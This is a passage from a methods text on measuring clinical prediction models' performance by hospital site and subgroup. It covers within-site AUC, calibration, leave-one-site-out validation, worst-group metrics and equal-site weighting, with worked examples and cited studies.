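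A model's measured performance also depends on how the outcome is defined. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) applied three common definitions of sepsis to 198,494 encounters and found that one model's performance varied substantially between them. Two hospitals that use different definitions could therefore report different results for the same model even if their patients were identical.

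### When the same findings carry a different risk

The hardest cause to correct is a real difference between hospitals in how findings relate to outcome. Ryu, Romero-Brufau and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing the Generalizability of a Clinical Machine Learning Model*, looked for such differences at five emergency departments of the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, using 47 predictors to predict hospital admission. Rochester supplied 64,161 visits for training, and New Prague, the smallest site, supplied 1,919. The pooled model had an AUC between 0.84 and 0.94 at the five sites, with 0.86 at New Prague.

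They then cut every site's data to the size of the smallest site's, New Prague, and retrained the pooled model. The AUC stayed at 0.86 at New Prague and fell by 0.01 to 0.06 at the other sites. Unequal sample sizes therefore did not explain why performance differed between these sites.

Finally, they trained a separate model for each site on equal numbers of visits and tested it everywhere:

| Trained at | Rochester | Phoenix | Eau Claire | Austin | New Prague |
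|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rochester | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| Phoenix | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Eau Claire | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Austin | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| New Prague | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.82 |

All five models do well at Eau Claire, including the four trained elsewhere, so admissions there are easier to predict. At Rochester, the local model reaches 0.85, but models from the other sites reach only 0.74 to 0.79. The Rochester model does poorly at New Prague. New Prague's test set had only 411 visits, so the margin of error is about 0.05 either way, but the gap between 0.71 and 0.82 is larger than that.

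Here the relation between findings and outcome probably differs between the hospitals. Rochester is a large trauma centre with 76 emergency beds, and New Prague has four. Staff decide whether to admit someone based on what the hospital can treat as well as on the patient. Ryu and colleagues found that much the same predictors mattered at every site, including age, arrival by ambulance and the nurse's urgency score, but to very different degrees.

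In prognosis too, the relation between predictors and outcomes can change, often because care improves. EuroSCORE estimates the risk of dying in hospital after heart surgery, and Van Calster and colleagues report its performance in 317,292 operations in Britain and Ireland. In 2001, 4.1% of patients died, and the average predicted risk was 5.6%. By 2011, the patients were older and the average predicted risk had risen to 7.6%, but only 2.8% died. The AUC stayed between 0.79 and 0.85. By van Amsterdam's argument, a change in the mix of patients alone would not have made a well-calibrated model overestimate risk so much, so better surgery and aftercare are a more likely explanation.

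Hospitals can also differ in this way at a single point in time. Van Calster and colleagues also cite a test of a covid-19 death model in 24 groups of patients from 16 countries. The researchers calculated that deaths in a new group could plausibly range from 0.23 to 1.89 times the number predicted. Such differences can arise even when the quality of care is the same, because patients with identical recorded findings may differ in something that affects their risk but isn't in the model, such as frailty.

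Departments within a single hospital can also differ. *Service-Specific Heterogeneity in Sepsis Variable Significance and Machine Learning Model Performance* reports that 95% of the variables studied had a statistically significant association with sepsis in the emergency department, but only 38% did in intensive care. Part of the difference may come from the number of patients, since weak associations are harder to detect in departments with fewer patients.

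### Differences between racial groups

In *Generalizability challenges of mortality risk prediction models*, Singh, Mhasawade and Chunara (2022) trained a separate model to predict death in hospital at each of the ten hospitals with the most stays in the eICU database, then tested every model at every hospital. AUC fell by a median of only 0.018 when a model was tested at another hospital, and in many cases it rose. The model from the largest hospital lost a median of 0.087. The amount of training data can't explain this larger loss, because each model was trained on 1,631 stays. The largest hospital's patients may have been easier to rank by risk.

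The team compared African American, Hispanic and Asian patients, as one group, with all other patients. Race was not a predictor in the models. The false negative rate differed between the groups by a median of 9 percentage points. At some hospitals the model missed more deaths in the minority group, and at others in the majority group. The differences did not vary with AUC or calibration, so a hospital can't tell from good overall figures whether a model performs equally well for both groups.

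The 9-point figure needs some caution because Singh and colleagues report the size of the difference regardless of its direction, so chance alone would produce some gap. One hospital had only 74 minority patients, and probably only a few of them died. When the team pooled hospitals into four regions, the median difference was 4 points, and the AUC hardly changed when a model moved from one region to another. The regional models had more training data, 5,000 stays each, so the improvement may come from the extra data as well as the variety of hospitals.

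### What could explain the gap at Mission Bay

The brain-injury rule is a diagnostic model, and most of its questions are about effects of the injury, such as loss of consciousness. By van Amsterdam's argument, a lower prevalence at Mission Bay would not by itself reduce the AUC there. Feng and colleagues did not test this inference.

For a single yes/no question, the AUC is easy to calculate:

AUC = (1 + share of injured children with "yes" − share of uninjured children with "yes") / 2

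In a hypothetical example, the notes mention loss of consciousness for 5% of uninjured children at both Oakland and Mission Bay, but for 80% of injured children at Oakland and 45% at Mission Bay. The AUC is then 0.875 at Oakland and 0.70 at Mission Bay, whatever the prevalence of injury at each hospital. In real data, too, AUC can differ between sites with the same prevalence. *Data-driven prediction of continuous renal replacement therapy survival* reports a model for critically ill patients on continuous dialysis that had an AUC of 0.835 at one Los Angeles hospital system and 0.633 at another, although 52% of patients had the outcome at both.

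A "yes" for loss of consciousness separated injured from uninjured children less well at Mission Bay, possibly because the injured children there had milder injuries. Feng and colleagues counted any diagnosis of brain injury, including mild ones, and a milder injury is less likely to knock a child out. This fits the team's explanation that Oakland receives sicker and more selectively referred children.

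Referral can also lower the AUC at Oakland, because a trauma centre receives badly hurt children without a brain injury, some of whom may also have lost consciousness. The team had also removed some of the referred children when cleaning the data.

The other possible explanation is a difference in how staff wrote notes. The agent asked whether a note mentioned something, so a note that left out a loss of consciousness would normally count as "no". If staff at Mission Bay recorded it less consistently, some injured children who had lost consciousness would be counted as if they had not.

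A hospital could separate these explanations with a modest amount of work. It could compare the share of "yes" answers among injured and uninjured children at each campus, and then have a doctor read the full records of injured Mission Bay children with a "no". If many of them had lost consciousness, the notes are the problem, and better note-taking could fix it. If they had stayed awake, their injuries were probably milder, and the rule would need other questions.

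### How one strong question crowds out the others

A rule with five questions can be adapted only slightly to differences between two campuses. The search for questions used the AUC of all children together, which depends little on how well a rule ranks children at the smaller campus. The AUC is calculated from pairs of one injured and one uninjured child. If Oakland supplied three quarters of the injured and of the uninjured children, 9 in 16 pairs would consist of two Oakland children, 6 would have one child from each campus, and only 1 would consist of two Mission Bay children. A question that raised the AUC within Mission Bay by 0.10 and changed nothing else would raise the overall AUC by only about 0.006.

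A question that separates Oakland's children very well is therefore easily selected for the rule, and it affects which questions are selected after it. Once loss of consciousness is in the rule, another question is selected for how well it ranks the children whom loss of consciousness leaves tied. Altered mental status, for example, may apply at Oakland to mostly the same children who lost consciousness, so it would add little there. At Mission Bay it might identify injured children who never lost consciousness, but this would hardly change the overall AUC. A question that ranks a few more Oakland children correctly is selected instead.

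This is less of a problem for longer models. The Mayo Clinic model had 47 predictors, including an indicator for each site, so a predictor that was useful at only one hospital did not have to displace another. The brain-injury search was also limited because it replaced one question at a time. Two questions that would help at Mission Bay only as a pair could not enter the rule unless one of them first raised the overall AUC on its own.

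## How to measure performance by site and subgroup

Evaluating a model by site takes five steps: describe each site's patients, calculate the AUC and calibration at each site, test the model at sites left out of its training, summarise how much the results vary, and compare subgroups within sites. This order helps because an apparent gap between subgroups may be a gap between sites, and a gap between sites may come from differences in their patients rather than from the model.

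### Describe each site

For each site, the description should give the number of patients, how many had the outcome, the dates, the main findings and the amount of missing data. An invented data set shows why totals are not enough:

| | Campus A | Campus B | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 600 | 200 | 800 |
| With the condition | 360 | 40 | 400 |
| Without the condition | 240 | 160 | 400 |
| Prevalence | 60% | 20% | 50% |

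The combined prevalence of 50% describes neither campus.

Real sites can differ much more. de Winkel, Maas and colleagues (2024), in *Pitfalls of single-study external validation illustrated with a model predicting functional outcome*, used data on 11,931 patients with bleeding around the brain from a burst aneurysm. Their model predicts death or severe disability at least three months later. The patients came from 14 trials and hospital registries, treated here as sites. Across them, the share of patients who arrived in poor condition ranged from 0% to 78%. Several studies had not recorded the aneurysm's size or position, which the model uses, so the team estimated the missing values from all the studies together. They acknowledge that this may have made the studies look more alike than they were.

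### Calculate the AUC within each site

Suppose a rule scores every patient at campus A as 1 and every patient at campus B as 0. It uses no medical information, but its AUC on the pooled data is 0.65.

The 400 patients with the condition and the 400 without it form 160,000 pairs. In 92,800 pairs, both patients come from the same campus and tie, and each tie counts as half. In 57,600 pairs, the patient with the condition is at campus A and the other is at campus B, so the rule ranks them correctly. It ranks the remaining 9,600 pairs incorrectly. The AUC is therefore (57,600 + 46,400) / 160,000 = 0.65. Within each campus, every pair ties and the AUC is 0.5, so the rule can't help a doctor at either campus tell which patients have the condition.

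Pooling can also make a good test look bad. A blood test might rank patients perfectly within each campus, but the laboratory at campus B might report values so high that all its patients score above everyone at campus A. The AUC would then be 1 at each campus but only 0.64 on the pooled data, slightly below that of the useless rule. Because pooling can make a test look better or worse than it is, a report should give the AUC within each site.

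*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) reports the same problem with chest X-rays. Pneumonia appeared in 34% of the images from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and 1.2% of those from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Ranking the images by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. A neural network trained on both sources reached 0.931 on the pooled test images, but only 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH. Networks trained and tested on a single hospital's images reached 0.802 at Mount Sinai and 0.750 at the NIH. Training on both sources hardly improved the ranking within either hospital, so most of the apparent gain came from comparing patients across hospitals.

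Zech and colleagues then built training sets with equal numbers of patients from the two hospitals and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%, varying only how they split the cases between the hospitals. Networks trained with a tenfold difference in prevalence between the hospitals scored higher on pooled test images than networks trained with equal prevalence, but not on images from a third hospital system, in Indiana.

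### Check calibration at each site

A useful check is to fit a small regression to each site's own patients:

actual log odds = a + b × L

L is the model's log odds for a patient, before conversion into a risk. The calibration slope, b, is 1 if the predicted risks are spread out correctly. A slope below 1 means they are too extreme, with high risks too high and low risks too low. The calibration intercept, a, shows whether the risks are too high or too low overall. Its ideal value is 0, and statisticians usually calculate it with b fixed at 1. Binuya, Engelhardt and colleagues (2022), in *Methodological guidance for the evaluation and updating of clinical prediction models*, reviewed 70 guidance papers and recommended reporting the slope and intercept along with a plot of predicted against observed risks.

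In the aneurysm study, patients from Utrecht had an AUC of 0.76, slightly above the average of 0.74. But their intercept was −1.03, so the odds of a bad outcome were about a third of those predicted (e^−1.03 = 0.36). A Utrecht patient with a predicted risk of 40% had an actual risk of about 19%.

### How uncertain a small site's AUC is

A standard error measures how much a figure would vary between samples of the same size, and a 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either way. The Hanley-McNeil formula gives an approximate standard error for an AUC of A, from m patients with the outcome and n without it:

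SE² = [A(1 − A) + (m − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (mn)

Q₁ = A / (2 − A) estimates the chance that two random patients with the outcome both score above one random patient without it. Q₂ = 2A² / (1 + A) estimates the chance that one random patient with the outcome scores above both of two random patients without it.

Mission Bay's AUC rose from 0.71 to 0.86 after weighting. With a hypothetical 30 injured and 30 uninjured children, an AUC of 0.71 has a standard error of about 0.07 and a 95% confidence interval from 0.58 to 0.84. For an AUC of 0.86, the standard error is about 0.05 and the interval is from 0.76 to 0.96.

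The original gap of 0.22 between the two campuses is about three standard errors, so chance alone would rarely produce it. The improvement of 0.15 is harder to judge. If the two AUCs came from different children, the improvement would be 1.8 standard errors, which is weak evidence. They came from the same campus's test children, so some of the chance errors probably cancel out. A paired test, such as DeLong's, accounts for this, but it needs both models' scores for every child.

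Collins, Ogundimu and Altman (2015), in *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model*, recommend testing a model on at least 100 patients with the outcome, and preferably 200 or more. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, treat such rules as only a starting point, because the number needed also depends on the model and the setting. They simulated 100 tests of a perfectly calibrated covid-19 model, each with 100 patients. Among patients with a predicted risk below 5%, the apparent observed risk ranged from about 0% to 30% across the tests.

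Some sites have too few cases for any comparison. *Default-threshold operating-point validation of a commercial chest radiograph AI system* covers four centres. Fluid in the lungs appeared in 1 of 299 patients at one centre and 0 of 79 at another, so the study treats differences between centres as descriptive only.

### Leave out one site at a time

Figures from each site show how a model performs at the hospitals that helped to build it. Leave-one-site-out validation estimates how it would perform at a new hospital. The steps are:

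1. Set aside all the patients from one site.
2. Build the model from scratch on the other sites, including the choice of predictors.
3. Calculate the AUC and calibration at the site set aside.
4. Return that site to the data, set aside the next one, and continue until every site has had its turn.

The final model is then fitted to data from all the sites. Each round produces a slightly different model, so the results apply to the procedure that built the final model. Choosing predictors on all the data and re-estimating only the coefficients in each round lets the left-out site influence the model tested on it. de Winkel and colleagues did this with a published set of predictors that other researchers had chosen on the same data, so their results may slightly overstate performance.

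Even so, their results varied widely. The usual check, which resamples patients from the pooled data, gave an AUC of 0.77. Leaving out each of the 14 studies in turn and testing the model on it gave AUCs from 0.52, about as good as a coin toss, to 0.84. Testing on only one of these studies could therefore have made the model look useless or excellent.

The method is less useful with few sites. In the invented data set, the model would train on only 200 patients if campus A were left out, 40 of them with the condition. A poor result at campus A could come from the small training set as much as from a difference between the campuses.

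Results can be imprecise even with many sites. In *Improving early prediction for adverse dengue outcomes*, Lam, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026) studied 2,230 patients with dengue at 11 sites in Asia and Latin America, and 304 of the patients developed moderate or severe disease. Vietnam had 59% of the patients, and Venezuela had 30. To look for differences between sites, they tested a simplified model on each site with at least ten moderate or severe cases, after building it on all the other sites. They concluded that the differences had a limited effect on the predictions, particularly on how well the model ranked patients.

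Ten cases are very few for that conclusion. The main model had an AUC of 0.68 on the day patients joined the study. At a site with 10 cases and 60 other patients, that AUC would have a standard error of about 0.10 and a 95% interval from 0.49 to 0.87. The model could have a serious problem at a site that small without anyone noticing.

### Tell a case-mix problem from a model problem

A low AUC at a new site may mean that the patients there are too alike for any model to rank them well, or that the model's coefficients don't suit them. *Assessing Discriminative Performance at External Validation of Clinical Prediction Models* (Nieboer, van der Ploeg and Steyerberg, 2016) separates these explanations with the model-based AUC, which is the AUC expected at a site, given its case mix, if every predicted risk were correct.

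The model-based AUC is calculated from simulated outcomes instead of the patients' real ones. Each simulation randomly assigns every patient an outcome based on their predicted risk, so a patient with a predicted risk of 30% has a 30% chance of a "yes". The AUC is calculated against these outcomes and averaged over at least 100 simulations. A site whose predicted risks are widely spread has a high model-based AUC.

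The refitted AUC is a second benchmark, which researchers get by re-estimating the model's coefficients on the site's own data. It shows roughly how well the same predictors could perform there, but at a small site it will be too high because of overfitting.

Nieboer and colleagues built a model of death within six months of a brain injury, using age, movement response and pupil reactions. The AUC was 0.71 in the trial that supplied the training data. They then tested it in 14 other studies, including these four:

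| Study | Observed AUC | Model-based AUC | Refitted AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLIN | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| HIT II | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| HIT I | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| APOE | 0.85 | 0.73 | 0.85 |

SLIN and HIT II have almost the same observed AUC, both a little below 0.71. In SLIN, this was as high as the mix of patients allowed, so the model needed no correction. In HIT II, the AUC could have reached 0.77 if the predicted risks had been right, so the model's coefficients were wrong for those patients. HIT I's AUC of 0.72 looks adequate because it is slightly above 0.71, but its patients varied more and should have been easier to rank by risk. In APOE, the findings were more strongly associated with death than the model's coefficients implied.

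In the aneurysm study, the IHAST trial enrolled no patients in poor condition. Its model-based AUC was 0.68 and its observed AUC 0.71, so case mix can explain the whole drop from 0.77. In another trial, IMASH, the model-based AUC was 0.78 and the observed AUC 0.52. By Nieboer and colleagues' definition, this drop comes from wrong predictions, since the patients were varied enough for an AUC of 0.78, although de Winkel and colleagues attribute it to case mix. The calibration slope in IMASH was 0.10, so patients with high and low predicted risks had almost the same outcomes. A result this odd makes it worth checking the data for coding errors before blaming the model.

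The model-based AUC can mislead for diagnostic models, because their predicted risks become wrong when the prevalence changes. In the earlier example, 80% of sick and 20% of healthy patients have a symptom. If a model using that symptom is built where half the patients are sick and then applied at a hospital where 10% are, its observed AUC stays at 0.80, but its model-based AUC is 0.75. Correcting the baseline risk for that hospital makes the two agree.

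### Test how well the data reveal the site

A membership model predicts which site a patient came from, using the clinical model's predictors and usually also the outcome. If its AUC is near 0.5, the site's patients resemble the others, so good performance there is little evidence that the clinical model would work on different patients. If the AUC is near 1, the site's patients are very different, which makes the site a hard test of the clinical model. In the invented data set, a membership model that uses only the outcome has an AUC of 0.70, because 60% of patients at campus A have the condition, compared with 20% at campus B.

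In the aneurysm study, the membership AUC ranged from 0.62 to 0.93. Patients in the study with the highest membership AUC were very different from the rest, but the prediction model still reached an AUC of 0.75 there. In Leeds, the membership AUC was 0.69 and the prediction model's AUC was only 0.66, which de Winkel and colleagues take as a sign that the model generalises poorly. But only 22 Leeds patients had a bad outcome, and the interval for the prediction model's AUC there, 0.52 to 0.79, includes the average of 0.74.

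A high membership AUC also means that a flexible model could use the site as a shortcut, as the campus rule does. *Application of convex hull analysis for the evaluation of data heterogeneity* reports that a classifier could tell apart any two of the hospitals it studied with an AUC of at least 0.94. Zech and colleagues trained a network to identify the hospital system a chest X-ray came from, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH images. Such results show that a clinical model could use the site, not that it does. Comparing the pooled AUC with the AUC within each site shows whether the model gains from using the site.

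### Summarise the spread between sites

With two or three sites, a table of every result is enough. With more, researchers often use a random-effects meta-analysis, which assumes that each site has its own true AUC and estimates the average and spread of these values. It gives more weight to more precise estimates, but the weights become more equal as the true values differ more.

The average AUC across the 14 aneurysm studies was 0.74, with a confidence interval from 0.70 to 0.78. That interval describes uncertainty in the average. The range of AUCs to expect at a new hospital is wider, about 0.6 to 0.9 by a rough calculation from the published figures. *Interpreting predictive performance in AI-based CCTA adipose-tissue models*, a comment on models that use heart scans, also cautions against treating a pooled AUC as the performance in any particular setting.

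Studies also report I², the share of the variation between results that chance does not explain. It was 92% for the AUC in the aneurysm study. I² does not measure the size of the differences. If every site has thousands of patients, chance explains very little of the variation, so I² can be high even when all the AUCs lie within a few hundredths of each other. The range of results is easier to interpret.

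An average also depends on whether it gives equal weight to each patient or to each campus. If a model had an AUC of 0.90 at campus A and 0.70 at campus B, and campus A had three times as many patients, the average would be 0.85 with equal weight for each patient and 0.80 with equal weight for each campus.

### Compare subgroups within sites

When data from all sites are pooled, a difference between sites can look like a difference between patient subgroups. Suppose a model misses 10% of patients with the condition at campus A and 30% at campus B, for boys and girls alike. Girls make up 100 of the 360 patients with the condition at campus A and 30 of the 40 at campus B. On the pooled data the model misses 15% of girls and 11% of boys with the condition, because a larger share of the girls are at campus B.

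Sites and subgroups can easily overlap, as in the dengue study, where 85% of the patients in Latin America were children, compared with 45% in Asia. Lam and colleagues therefore compared children and adults within Asia, where the model performed about equally well for both. It performed less well in Latin America. Only about 57 of the Latin American patients were adults, and about eight of them would have become seriously ill if their rate matched the 14% in the whole study.

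Dividing a small site into subgroups quickly leaves too few patients in each. At campus B, with 40 cases and 160 other patients, an AUC of 0.80 has a standard error of about 0.04. If the campus is split into two equal groups, the standard error in each rises to about 0.06. With four groups it rises to about 0.09, and each 95% confidence interval is about 0.35 wide.

The false negative rate is even less certain because it is calculated only from patients with the condition. If the model misses 4 of campus B's 40 cases, the rate is 10%, with a 95% interval from about 3% to 24%. In a subgroup with 10 cases, one miss also gives a rate of 10%, but the interval runs from almost 0% to about 45%.

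Testing many subgroups makes false alarms likely. If a model performs equally well in every group, 20 independent tests at the usual 5% level have a 64% chance of finding at least one "significant" gap. Comparing only the best and worst groups also exaggerates the gap. Among ten separate groups, each with 20 cases and 80 other patients and a true AUC of 0.80, the highest and lowest measured AUCs will differ by about 0.19 on average.

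Researchers can limit this by choosing a few subgroups in advance and adjusting for the number of tests. The Holm procedure sorts the p-values and applies the strictest threshold to the smallest. *Clinical Comparator Dependence of Inflammatory and Hematologic Biomarker Discrimination for Sepsis* uses it for 55 comparisons between blood markers. The smallest p-value must be below 0.05/55, or about 0.0009, the next below 0.05/54, and so on until one misses its threshold.

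Adjustment also makes it easier to miss a real gap, especially in a small group. A non-significant result there does not show that the model works equally well for everyone. Reporting an interval such as 0.55 to 0.90, rather than only "no significant difference", lets readers see that the question is still open.

### Find the worst group before or after averaging

Some evaluations summarise subgroups by the result for the worst-off group. With several hospitals, it matters whether one averages over hospitals before or after finding that group. Take two invented models and two hospitals of equal size, each with as many women as men among its patients with the condition. The table gives false negative rates:

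| | Hospital 1, women | Hospital 1, men | Hospital 2, women | Hospital 2, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 4% | 16% | 16% | 4% |
| Model Y | 12% | 12% | 12% | 12% |

If we average over hospitals first, Model X has an error rate of 10% for both women and men, so its worst-group error rate is 10%, lower than Model Y's 12%. If we instead find the worst group in each hospital and then average, Model X's error rate is 16%, which is higher than Model Y's. The first method averages the high error rate for men at hospital 1 with lower rates for men elsewhere, but the men at hospital 1 are still subject to the high rate.

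*Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift* (You, Ou and colleagues, 2026) found this effect in data from 82 American hospitals. The paper studies prediction sets, which list a patient's plausible outcomes according to a model (death, survival or both) and should contain the true outcome 90% of the time. It measures how far the rate for the worst-off group was from 90%, and compares a single threshold for all patients with separate thresholds for patients with and without a certain measurement.

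For a logistic regression, separate thresholds reduced the worst group's error by 2.1 percentage points when patients were pooled across hospitals, but by only 0.7 points when the worst group was first identified within each hospital. Most of the difference came from errors that had cancelled out between hospitals when patients were pooled.

For a model based on decision trees, the result changed from 0.5 points better to 0.2 points worse when each hospital had the same weight for both groups. The results differed because pooling gives a hospital more influence on the results of groups that are common there. Neither difference was clearly larger than chance would produce, so this case shows that the estimate changed but does not prove harm to patients.

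Finding the worst group within each hospital first is closer to what patients experience, but it is also noisier, because the worst of several small groups often scores lowest by chance. In simulations by You and colleagues with 25 patients in each group at each hospital, the apparent best performer was often not the true one. A sensible compromise is to report both versions, state the order of steps in each, and leave out groups below a minimum size set in advance.

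### What reporting guidelines ask for

*TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) is the main checklist that medical journals use for reporting studies of prediction models. It has 27 main items and covers both regression and machine learning. Under the checklist, authors should give the number and location of the centres and describe each data source, including its sample size, outcomes and missing data. They should report performance with confidence intervals, including for key subgroups such as sociodemographic groups, and describe any steps they took to make the model fair.

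TRIPOD+AI is less strict about differences between hospitals. It includes these results only "if examined", and refers authors to a separate checklist, TRIPOD-Cluster (Debray, Collins and colleagues, 2023, *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data*). A cluster is a group of patients from one hospital, region or study. TRIPOD-Cluster includes performance with uncertainty intervals "overall and for each cluster", and the results of any comparison between clusters.

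Researchers who do not account for clustering can use the general checklist, although Debray and colleagues recommend that they disclose this. They can therefore follow TRIPOD+AI without reporting any results by site. Both checklists set minimum standards for reporting, not for model quality.

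## How to compute and apply equal-site weights

After finding a performance gap between sites, a team can refit the model with sample weights. The simplest choice is equal-site weighting, which gives every site the same total weight, regardless of how many patients it supplied, and divides that weight equally among the site's patients.

### The formula and what it optimises

With N patients in total, S sites and n_s patients at site s, the weight of each patient at site s is

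w_s = N / (S × n_s)

The invented data set from the previous section has 600 patients at campus A and 200 at campus B. Each campus A patient gets a weight of 800 / (2 × 600) = 0.667, and each campus B patient gets a weight of 800 / (2 × 200) = 2. Each campus then has a total weight of 400, and the weights add up to 800, the number of patients.

The scikit-learn function *sklearn.utils.class_weight.compute_class_weight* uses the same formula to weight outcomes. If a user gives it the column of campus names instead of outcomes, it returns the weights 0.667 and 2.

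With these weights, a logistic regression looks for the coefficients that maximise the weighted log-likelihood:

ℓ = Σ wᵢ × [yᵢ ln(pᵢ) + (1 − yᵢ) ln(1 − pᵢ)]

Here yᵢ is 1 if patient i has the condition and 0 otherwise, and pᵢ is the predicted risk. The expression in square brackets is the penalty for a wrong prediction with its sign reversed, so maximising ℓ is the same as minimising the weighted sum of penalties. Because everyone at a site has the same weight, the sum simplifies to

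ℓ = (N / S) × (average at site 1 + average at site 2 + … + average at site S)

where each average is the mean of the bracketed expression over one site's patients. The number of patients at a site has dropped out.

Equal-site weights give the best-fitting model for a population with equal numbers of patients from each site, though such a population usually doesn't exist. A hospital group that wants the fewest errors across all its patients should keep the real proportions, here 3 to 1. Equal weights make more sense if the group will judge the model campus by campus, or if the 3-to-1 ratio only reflects how the researchers collected the data.

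### The effect on the baseline risk

Equal-site weights keep the prevalence at 60% in campus A and 20% in campus B. But they lower the overall prevalence from 50% to 40%, because campus B now makes up half of the weighted data. This lower prevalence changes the model's baseline.

Suppose a model uses one symptom, which 80% of patients with the condition and 20% of the others have at both campuses. A pooled logistic regression without the campus as a predictor gives these results:

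| | Baseline b₀ | Risk with the symptom | Risk without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model without weights | −1.39 | 80% | 20% |
| Model with equal-site weights | −1.79 | 73% | 14% |
| Correct values at campus A | −0.98 | 86% | 27% |
| Correct values at campus B | −2.77 | 50% | 6% |

The symptom's coefficient is 2.77 in every row. Only the baseline changes, by −0.41, the difference between the log odds of 40% and 50%. The weighted model is closer to the truth at campus B and further from it at campus A, but it is wrong at both.

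If the model also includes campus as a predictor, the campus coefficient accounts for the difference in prevalence. The predicted risks in this example are then correct at both campuses, with or without weights.

### Effective sample size

Unequal weights make estimates less precise. To see by how much, take an average of n measurements that each have variance σ². If all count equally, the variance of the average is σ²/n. If measurement i has weight wᵢ, it is σ² × Σwᵢ² / (Σwᵢ)². The effective sample size is the n that makes the two equal:

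n_eff = (Σwᵢ)² / Σwᵢ²

Survey statisticians know this as Kish's formula. In the invented data it gives 800² / (600 × 0.667² + 200 × 2²) = 600, so the 800 weighted patients are about as informative as 600 equally weighted ones. For equal-site weights the formula reduces to

n_eff = S² / (1/n₁ + 1/n₂ + … + 1/n_S)

With sites of 9,000 and 100 patients, the effective sample size is 4 / (1/9,000 + 1/100), or about 396 out of 9,100. The small site limits this figure, because ten times as many patients at the large site would raise it only to 400, while 100 more patients at the small site would nearly double it, to 783.

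The formula assumes that every patient is equally informative, so it is a rough guide. For a yes/no outcome, applying it to only the patients with the condition is also useful. If 10% of patients have the condition at each site, the small site has 10 cases and the large site has 900. Under equal-site weights, the 10 cases together get the same total weight as the 900, and the effective number of cases is about 40.

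### Capping and partial weights

At sites of 9,000 and 100, full equal weighting gives each patient at the small site 90 times the weight of a patient at the large one. A team can soften this by capping, which means choosing a maximum weight and reducing any larger weight to it. A smoother option is a partial weight, in which n_s has a power between 0 and −1:

w_s is proportional to n_s^(−a), with a between 0 and 1

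With a = 0, everyone has the same weight, and with a = 1, the sites have equal totals. At a = 0.5, each site's total weight is proportional to the square root of its size. The table compares the options for the two very unequal sites:

| Scheme | Weight of a small-site patient relative to a large-site patient | Small site's share of total weight | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| No weights | 1 | 1% | 9,100 |
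| Partial, a = 0.5 | 9.5 | 10% | 5,499 |
| Equal-site, capped at 10 | 20 | 18% | 2,504 |
| Equal-site | 90 | 50% | 396 |

Campuses A and B are much closer in size, so there is less to gain from partial weights. With a = 0.5, the weights would be 0.85 for campus A and 1.46 for campus B. Campus B would have 37% of the total weight, and the effective sample size would be 746, compared with 600 under full equal-site weights.

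Since no formula gives the right cap or power, a team can fix either in advance, or try several values and compare them on validation data within each site. Picking the value that looks best on the small site's test patients would fit the model to the test data.

### Group-by-outcome weights do something else

The fairness literature has a well-known scheme that developers can easily mistake for equal-site weighting. The computer scientists Kamiran and Calders proposed weights that make group membership and outcome independent in the training data. The weight for a patient in group g with outcome y is

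w = (share of patients in g × share of patients with y) / share of patients with both

At campus A, 75% of all patients come from that campus, 50% have the condition, and 45% fit both descriptions, so the weight for its cases is 0.75 × 0.50 / 0.45 = 0.833. The four combinations compare as follows:

| | A, with condition | A, without | B, with condition | B, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 360 | 240 | 40 | 160 |
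| Equal-site weight | 0.667 | 0.667 | 2 | 2 |
| Weighted total | 240 | 160 | 80 | 320 |
| Group-by-outcome weight | 0.833 | 1.25 | 2.5 | 0.625 |
| Weighted total | 300 | 300 | 100 | 100 |

Group-by-outcome weights give both campuses a prevalence of 50%, but campus A still has three times the total weight of campus B. Multiplying these weights by the equal-site weights would equalise both prevalence and site weight, with a weighted total of 200 for each combination of campus and outcome. Each of campus B's 40 cases would then have a weight of 5, and the effective sample size would be 419. If a paper reports only that it "weighted the sites equally", readers cannot tell which scheme it used.

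Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, give the effect of group-by-outcome weights on predicted risks. If an unpenalised logistic regression includes the group as a predictor and fits the data well, the weights shift the log odds for everyone in a group by

log odds of the overall prevalence − log odds of the group's own prevalence

The shift is −0.41 at campus A and +1.39 at campus B. A campus A patient with a true risk of 60% would get a predicted risk of 50%, and so would a campus B patient with a true risk of 20%. The smaller group usually has the larger shift, because the overall prevalence is closer to the larger group's.

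Such a shift can be justified if the difference in prevalence comes from the records, for instance if one campus tests fewer patients and so misses cases. If the difference is real, the weights make the predicted risks wrong at both campuses and change how many patients the model misses in each group.

### Balancing the outcomes damages calibration

Giving both outcomes equal total weight, regardless of site, is a correction for outcome imbalance. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues found that such corrections made predicted risks far too high in data on ovarian tumours. Newer evidence covers many more conditions and types of model.

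Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026), in *Tipping the Balance*, used ten clinical data sets with 605,842 patients in total. Where possible, they asked the developers of published models to retrain their models, changing only the balance of outcomes in the training data. They made the two outcomes equally common in three ways: by copying patients with the rarer outcome, by discarding patients with the more common one, and by using SMOTE, which creates artificial patients by interpolating between real ones. They left the test data unbalanced.

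Balancing generally did not improve the ranking of patients. The AUC typically changed by −0.002 after copying, −0.004 after discarding and −0.01 after SMOTE. Ranking clearly improved in only one model, which predicted low blood sugar in intensive care. Its AUC rose from 0.88 to 0.91 after discarding, but its Brier score, the average squared difference between predicted risk and outcome, worsened from 0.016 to 0.118.

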